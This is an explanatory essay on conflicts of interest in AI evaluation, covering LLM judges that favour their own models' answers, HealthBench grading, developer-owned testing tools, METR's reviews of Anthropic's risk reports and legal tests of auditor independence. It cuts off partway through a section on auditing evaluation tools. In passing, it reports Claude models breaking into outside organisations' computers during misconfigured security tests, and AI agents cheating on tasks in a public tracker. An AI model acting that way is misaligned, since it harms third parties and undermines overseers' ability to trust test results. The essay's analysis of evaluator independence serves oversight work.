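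HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, scores answers with rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the criteria. One adds 7 points if the answer says that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another subtracts 8 points if the answer tells someone who has missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

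Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth 7 and 5 points and a third that subtracts 8 points for dangerous advice. The maximum is 12 points, so an answer that meets only the first criterion scores 58%. If the judge finds that the answer also contains the dangerous advice, that single yes-or-no verdict lowers the score by 67 percentage points, to about −8%.

### Why preferring your own answers isn't always bias

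An OpenAI team that needs an AI judge has good reasons to use an OpenAI model, since the team knows how it behaves and has easy access to it. But a model that has learned to write in a certain style may also favor that style when grading. OpenAI's models would then benefit from the choice of judge, even if the team was trying to be fair.

Researchers call this self-preference. It can be defined as follows:

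self-preference = judge's win rate for its own family's answers − people's win rate for the same answers

A family here means the models one developer sells under the same name, such as GPT or Claude. Suppose a judge picks its own family's answers in 62 of 100 comparisons. Those answers may be better, so this alone isn't evidence of bias. If people pick them in 54 of the same comparisons, the self-preference is 8 percentage points.

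With 100 comparisons, those 8 points could be luck. If the judge and the people disagreed on 30 of them, the judge must have sided with its own family in 19 and against it in 11. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With 1,000 comparisons and the same percentages, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

The formula also treats people's choices as correct. If AI judges generally rate long answers higher than people do, a judge whose own family writes long answers will seem to favour its family, even though it would rate other models' long answers just as highly. Researchers can rule this out by having judges from other developers grade the same answers. Many studies use only this comparison between AI judges, because it is much cheaper than human grading.

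### How large self-preference is

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported an early finding that language models could recognise their own text, such as summaries of news articles, and tended to favour it. According to Pombal and colleagues, the models' self-preference correlated with how well they could identify their own output.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent measurement and one of the largest. In it, eight models from four developers answered 620 medical questions that doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

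The table shows five of the eight models. The average places are calculated from the study's published averages and win rates. One difference looks slightly off because of rounding.

| Model | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own | Average place from the other judges | Average place from itself | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
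| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

The first column of figures would be a poor measure of bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked most rivals above itself, but it still ranked its own answers slightly higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges already gave it an average place of 2.0, so the difference between its ranking and theirs could not have been much larger than 1.0. The study therefore can't show that Opus 5 is a fairer judge than the GPT models, which the other judges ranked lower, making a larger difference possible.

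The GPT models' large differences still matter because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review cited by Ansari and colleagues. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average difference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

Doctors haven't finished marking the answers, so the high scores that models give their own answers could sometimes be deserved. A model that gets a drug dose right will also score that dose highly, even if the other seven models get it wrong. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even the weakest models favoured their own answers.

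Awuni and colleagues studied four families of openly available models. They had models judge answers from other models in the same family and from other families, but never their own. They first compared how often a judge supported its own family with how often it supported the others. This measure made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

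The researchers then compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available wins, and the other judges gave them 42.1%, so Yi favoured its own family by 7.6 percentage points. The effect was also 7.6 points for Qwen, and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human choices on about 250 of the comparisons did not reduce it.

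Familiarity may partly explain the bias. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text, and by this measure writing from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as writing from other families. Adjusting for predictability removed 61% of the statistical effect, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it causes the bias.

Clearer criteria don't necessarily remove self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on tasks that a computer can mark with certainty. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. A strong model's errors may also be harder to spot, but when the researchers grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the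 four groups. On simple instructions such as "no commas", however, the effect was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes another explanation for part of these results. A model that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Accounting for this removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

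Some studies find little or no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts people's ratings and the average effect among judges from other families, which makes it a stricter test than most. None of the three families showed a detectable preference for its own answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own than the other judges were.

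The bias varies by judge and task, so an average across studies would be a poor guide to any one benchmark. A company that uses its own model as a judge should measure the bias for that judge on that task. Averaging several judges' scores helps, but Pombal and colleagues found that even a panel of judges from five model families didn't fully remove the bias.

### Judges that taught the models they grade

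A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model was trained on the judge's answers. Many developers train models on answers written by a stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where the model that wrote the training answers, or a closely related model, later grades the trained model.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, the leakage score for the pair is 20%.

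The researchers varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation to the judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from student models of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead produced scores close to zero, so leakage doesn't always occur.

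The judge models couldn't reliably recognise their own student models' answers, but a simple classifier identified the correct student 82% of the time. The students had evidently learned patterns that affected the judges. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini roughly halved.

Preference leakage makes it harder to tell who benefits from the choice of judge. A start-up that trained its model on GPT's answers could gain from an OpenAI judge, although OpenAI has no stake in the start-up's success. Even readers who know which judge a benchmark used often can't check for this, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

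### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria written by the physicians. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades answers against these criteria.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 was also among the models that outscored doctors, so it graded its own answers. Ansari and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges may prefer medical answers written by AI to those written by humans, partly because of the AI answers' length and style. Human graders are therefore more necessary when comparing doctors with AI models than when comparing two AI models.

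OpenAI checked its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of the cases. GPT-4.1's agreement with them, measured by macro F1, was 0.709.

F1 combines the PPV and sensitivity of the grader's verdicts, taking the physicians' verdicts as correct. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and it equals 1 when the grader agrees with the physicians on every verdict. A program that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its macro F1 would be below 0.45.

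Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.681 for physicians' agreement with one another. This supports OpenAI's claim that its grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. A smaller check in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, was less favourable to the graders, which scored about 0.67 on 52 conversations in English, compared with 0.73 for the physicians.

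The check covers only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and the grader may be better or worse at judging those.

Good overall agreement also doesn't rule out self-preference. Suppose a grader gets 20% of its verdicts wrong for every developer's models. For rivals' models, half of the errors are too generous and half too harsh, so they cancel out. For OpenAI's models, three quarters are too generous. OpenAI's models gain 15 percentage points from generous errors and lose 5 from harsh ones, a net advantage of 10 points, although the grader is equally accurate for every developer. To detect this, OpenAI would have to report generous and harsh errors separately for each developer's models.

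Pombal and colleagues looked for self-preference on HealthBench by comparing 12 judges with a majority vote of five AI models. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by more than 4 points out of 100. A small Gemma model overrated itself by almost 11, while the Llama family showed no strong preference. Another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, underrated GPT-5 by about 2 points. The study didn't test GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, so that model's bias remains unknown. Its bias toward newer OpenAI models that write differently could well be small.

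Researchers can answer this question themselves by using a different grader, because OpenAI published the conversations, criteria and code. As a safeguard, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the model and the first grader come from the same developer.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 did better than doctors who had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, so OpenAI was promoting its product with scores its model had given itself. OpenAI did deduct points for long answers, which makes it harder for a chatbot to raise its score by writing more.

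### Testing software that developers own

AI companies also own software that other people use to test AI models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which tests models for bad behaviour such as deception. An AI agent holds long conversations with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts. *Petri* describes the first trial, in which Anthropic ran the software on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions.

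Anthropic has used Petri, a tool for testing AI models, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). It therefore had a stake in how Petri defined and scored bad behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic no longer controls new versions, but they build on Anthropic's design.

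Promptfoo is moving in the opposite direction, from independence to ownership by an AI developer. Companies use it to look for security flaws in their AI systems, for example by trying to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. OpenAI agreed to buy it on 9 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026), and neither side disclosed the terms. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its AI agent platform for companies. Some of Promptfoo's users will therefore be using software owned by OpenAI to test OpenAI's products.

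Epic publishes evaluation-instruments, a package for grading AI-written clinical text, alongside Seismometer on its open-source page. Epic has a stake in the results whenever a hospital uses the package to grade text from Epic's own products.

| Software | Open to inspection | What the company could still influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petri | Code and test scenarios | Anthropic wrote the original scenarios and chooses which of its own results to publish |
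| Promptfoo | Code | OpenAI could decide which attacks to add, which judge to recommend and how quickly to support rivals' models |
| evaluation-instruments | Code | Epic can choose the wording of the criteria and the starting settings |

The companies can argue that open code and many users protect against abuse. If OpenAI made Promptfoo test GPT models less strictly, an outside programmer could find the change, publicise it and release a corrected copy. Webster and D'Angelo say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software will remain open source and that more than 350,000 developers have used it. Teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, rely on it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI promised to keep the current licence. Petri also has expert users, including the UK AI Security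 Institute, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI would resort to crude manipulation, since it would risk its reputation for a small gain. It is a weaker reason to rule out omissions. A programmer can notice a line of code that favours GPT models, but is less likely to notice that nobody has added a test for a new weakness in them. Most users never read the code. Epic's evaluation-instruments has far fewer potential readers than Promptfoo, and only 11 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 244 for Seismometer.

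Open code also can't reveal how a closed judge model will grade. If a Petri user chooses Claude as the judge, the code contains the instructions Claude receives, but Claude's verdicts depend on its training, which Anthropic keeps private. To learn whether Claude excuses deception by another Claude model more readily than deception by GPT, someone would have to give the same transcripts to people, or to judges from other companies, and compare the scores.

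## Disclosure and independence

The two remedies usually proposed for a conflict of interest are to disclose it or to have someone without a stake do the evaluation. Disclosure is far more common. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include it. It takes little effort, and it would let OpenAI keep paying for benchmarks and Epic keep giving away testing software, as long as readers knew.

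If a company discloses only its stake, for example by stating that it funded a benchmark, readers have to guess how much that stake changed the result. The company can also disclose its choices, such as the outcome definition and the threshold, which may let readers recalculate the result under different ones.

### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is the best-known evidence that disclosing a stake can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The researchers asked 147 students to act as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, and they suggested a value to an estimator.

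Estimators guessed the value of jars that held $18.16 on average, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. In one of these two groups, estimators saw a large bold note under the adviser's suggestion disclosing this incentive.

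| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
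| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive and by $7.10 when they did. The estimators seem to have become more sceptical, since the typical gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew by about $2.50, but that didn't offset the $4 rise in the suggestions.

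Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount a suggestion can suggest a higher figure to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In one experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted to push their answer in a particular direction. The warnings made no detectable difference.

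In the coin-jar experiment, the students estimating the jars' value generally guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes helped them, and an undisclosed conflict hardly hurt them. When advisers disclosed their incentive, the average guess was almost exactly right, at $18.14, but individual guesses missed by more. To allow for the students' tendency to guess low, the researchers also measured errors against the estimates of advisers who were paid for accuracy. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 with those advisers, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. The effect on the students' earnings was only borderline significant.

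A second study avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Its 261 participants kept the same partner for all four houses. Advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 if they didn't have to disclose their incentive and $255,000 if they did. The estimators now discounted the advice significantly, which made their guesses more accurate, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first study.

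Disclosure can backfire, but it can also improve advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, cite three later papers in which it did. These experiments gave advisers other reasons to behave well, such as possible penalties, a reputation to protect or a reminder of their professional duties. Disclosure laws have also had mixed effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on rules that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several types of drug, including generic ones. A federal law from 2012 had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying larger sums to fewer doctors.

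In six experiments with 1,766 people, Sah and Feiler found that disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt honest advisers. People trusted an adviser less after learning about a conflict, even when they could see for themselves that the advice was good. Trust fell less when people learned that the conflict was outside the adviser's control. If the advice went against the adviser's own interest, disclosure could raise trust.

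An AI company with a sound evaluation therefore has a reason to keep quiet about its stake, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. The coin-jar experiment is a reason to require more than disclosure of the stake. A company that expects readers to take five points off its score could try more prompts until it gains five points. It is unknown whether AI companies react like the student advisers, but inflating scores this way would be harder if they also had to disclose how many prompts they tried.

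### The US rule on clinical prediction tools

A US rule that took effect in January 2025 required both kinds of disclosure. It applied to medical records software with federal certification, which hospitals need in order to take part in some Medicare programs. If such software came with a prediction tool, such as a sepsis alert, the developer had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what they covered:

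- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, intended patients, known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

One attribute was who had tested the tool on outside data. A developer could answer that this information was unavailable, but a buyer would at least see the gap. If the rule had existed when hospitals first bought Epic's sepsis model, they could have checked whether anyone except Epic had tested it. They might still not have learned how Epic decided which patients had sepsis, which mattered at least as much.

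The government is now dropping the requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, published the HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. The rule removes the source attributes and a duty to manage the tools' risks. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the documents while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

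A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This answers ONC's first reason well, because a committee deciding whether to switch the tool on has time to study a validation report, even if a nurse on a night shift does not.

The cost argument is harder to assess. Pennic (2026) reports expected savings of $1.55 billion in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but that figure covers the whole rule. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that HTI-5 removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven, so the source attributes may account for only a small part of the savings. The last reason is weaker still, because many prediction tools built into medical records fall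 outside the FDA's review.

Software companies also had a stake in the rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of medical records software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. It didn't mention the source attributes in its statement.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Epic has said it will keep supplying such documents and evaluation tools. A large hospital group can probably insist on them, but a small one may have to accept whatever its vendor offers. Vendors' documents will also be harder to compare without a common list of what to disclose.

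### Six questions about independence

Disclosure leaves the interested party in charge of the evaluation. The alternative is an independent evaluator, but "independent" often means only that the evaluator works for another organisation. The auditors in Gujarat did too, and they falsely reported many plants as being within the legal limits. It is more useful to ask separate questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator? If the company being tested does, a lenient evaluator will get more work.
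2. Who pays?
3. Who controls access to the system, its data and the staff who built it?
4. Who can block or edit the published results?
5. Who owns the evaluation tool, including the test questions?
6. Who hopes for future business from whom?

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not in others. Under the FrontierMath contract, for example, Epoch AI could publish any company's score, but OpenAI owned the questions.

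Some of these questions are also easier to address with a rule than others. Removing a veto takes one sentence in a contract, but a contract can't easily stop evaluators from wanting to be invited back.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) as low. The rating in February had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The evaluation group METR reviewed the part of the report on misalignment in October.

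In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

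The reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring.

METR does well on funding. It is a nonprofit that relies on donations, and it has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. It does worse on access and publication. The reviewers worked from the internal report alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. For a review in March, METR (2026) had received an unredacted report and other materials. A company that controls access can reduce it from one review to the next.

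Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is good evidence that Anthropic didn't use its powers to protect itself in this case. But a veto can still influence reviewers who know about it while they are writing, and readers might not hear about a review that a company had blocked.

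Anthropic had already announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in its offices with company laptops and internal tools, and have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) describes these terms in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

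METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on more access than its earlier review. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the extra access may not explain that conclusion.

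Each review covered one section of the report. The Next Web argues that the most serious disclosure was in another section. There, Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Readers who hear that METR reviewed "the risk report" could easily assume that METR checked that section too.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects METR's role as a check on Anthropic. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR is too small and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take back.

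The point about powers is correct, and the new terms don't change it. METR's critical conclusions in October are some evidence that social ties didn't prevent criticism, so the point about those ties needs more care. Friendships may matter more for smaller decisions, such as which questions to press or how to word a finding.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and none of them could block the industry-wide report. This arrangement probably weakens each company's control, since people would notice if one dropped out.

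### An evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic directly pays a second outside evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will try to make Anthropic's newest models misbehave and will test their safeguards. It is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

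Anthropic itself says this isn't the right way to fund evaluation. It would prefer money from a pool or from governments, but says neither source exists yet. A pool would resemble the central fund that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial, but it wouldn't by itself assign auditors at random, as that trial did.

In its update, Anthropic says an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet this test, because it is a huge firm with many other clients. But the team that evaluates Anthropic could still depend heavily on this contract.

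Accounting had a similar problem. Cain notes that by 2000 many audit firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. That year, US regulators made audit firms disclose how much each client paid them and for what. In 2001, Enron revealed that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the overstatement. Accenture and Anthropic could also disclose what they pay each other, but that wouldn't remove the conflict.

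### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers and also publicly ranks their models. In early December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

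Gray Swan and METR get nearly opposite answers to the six questions:

| Question | METR's October review | Gray Swan's tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Gray Swan started the tracker itself |
| Who paid? | METR, from donations | Gray Swan, from its own business |
| Who controlled access? | Anthropic | Nobody in particular, since any customer can test a released model |
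| Who could block publication? | Anthropic | Gray Swan |
| Who owned the tool? | Anthropic wrote the risk report and METR judged it | Gray Swan |
| Who hopes for more business? | METR needs further access but has nothing to sell | Gray Swan, from the companies it ranks |

A ranking can attract business in two ways. A company that does badly may buy testing to improve its score, and a company that already buys testing may expect a high ranking. These incentives conflict, so it isn't obvious which models they would favour. Gray Swan has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did best. This isn't evidence of bias, because companies that pay for security testing probably care more about security and may have used what they learned to train their models.

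The gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is too large for a slightly generous choice of scenarios to explain, but a few scenarios that happened to suit one developer's models could produce the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. Readers could judge the tracker better if Gray Swan listed next to each model whether its developer was a client and whether it had seen the scenarios before the test.

### Two legal definitions

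New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws that define an independent evaluator of AI. It covers software that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. Employers can't use such software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

Under the law, auditors don't count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so the law does little to address the incentive that mattered most in Gujarat.

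The city limits the auditor's discretion by specifying the main metric, the ratio of the tool's selection rates for different groups. The four-fifths rule uses the same kind of ratio, but the city's law doesn't set a pass mark.

Compliance seems to be poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer doesn't need an audit if it uses no such tool, or if it decides its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to count. Outsiders can't tell which of these applies.

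The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. They concluded that the law was too vague about what makes an auditor independent, and that auditors, vendors and employers had decided this for themselves.

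AI companies can sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to have outside evaluators test those models for serious risks, such as help with building weapons. The evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company must not control their conclusions.

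| | New York City | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the evaluator checks | Bias in hiring tools | Serious risks from the most advanced AI models |
| Main test of independence | No role in the tool, no job with the employer or vendor, no financial interest | No dependence on the company and no control by it |
| Skill required | None specified | Expertise in the risk and in testing models |
| Access | Not guaranteed | The company must provide enough access, information and time |
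| Ways to avoid outside evaluation | Use no covered tool | Show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or search for an evaluator and fail to find one |

The EU code is better on evaluators' skill and access, which New York does not ensure. Its weakness, shown in the last row, is that a company can go ahead without an outside evaluation if it announces a search, gets no suitable applicants and tells the authorities. The company must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception may be reasonable while there are so few qualified evaluators, but the company also decides who is qualified.

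Neither definition would clearly exclude Accenture. Its fee isn't a financial interest in the way that owning shares is, and a firm of its size may not depend on one client. The definitions also don't mention friendships. METR would probably meet both.

### What independent evaluators can lack

An evaluator can meet every definition of independence and still do a poor job. The developer's staff usually know the model better and can test it before anyone else sees it, so they may find problems an outsider would miss.

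Outside specialists make mistakes as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it was online. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the configuration rather than its models, but the error was serious.

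The same episode also shows that outside review can help uncover incidents before the reviewer has evaluated anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It noticed only while gathering material for METR that it had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

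Better access brings security risks, because an evaluator that knows a company's secrets is worth attacking. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to read internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near misses. An AI company could cite cases like these to justify sharing less, even if its real reason was to avoid criticism.

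Access also isn't much use without good methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at the benchmarks.

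A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements. An evaluator of AI risk often has no such record to check against and has to rely on judgement, so two honest evaluators could disagree about the same evidence. Cotra's solution is for companies to publish more of the evidence, so that the public doesn't have to rely on one evaluator's opinion. Companies can't safely publish everything, since some details would help attackers, but they could publish much of the rest. Several outside groups could then check the same claim, including groups the company didn't choose.

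## How to audit an evaluation tool

An outside group that checks an AI company's claims often has to use an evaluation tool built by the company or by someone else with a stake in the results. In that case, it should audit the tool too. Each of the six checks below catches something the others miss, and the later ones generally require more resources.

| Check | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
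| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List every choice and who made it | Code, settings and documents | Defaults set by an interested party | Whether a choice matters, and choices that nobody recorded |
| Rerun the evaluation under all reasonable alternatives | Raw outputs and true outcomes | Flattering settings | Faults that every version shares |
| Score systems of known quality | Permission to submit made-up outputs | Credit for doing nothing or for wrong answers | Slight favouritism |
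| Relabel a random sample blind | Qualified reviewers | Wrong answer keys and grading errors | Mistakes that the reviewers share with the tool |
| Compare each maker's items with other makers' | A record of who wrote each item | An advantage from writing the items | An advantage from the scoring rule |
| Repeat the test on fresh items | New items of equal difficulty, kept private | Memorised questions | Bias in the kind of task |

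### List every choice and who made it

The auditor writes down each setting, who chose it and what else would have been reasonable. For a hospital's test of a sepsis model, the list might begin like this:

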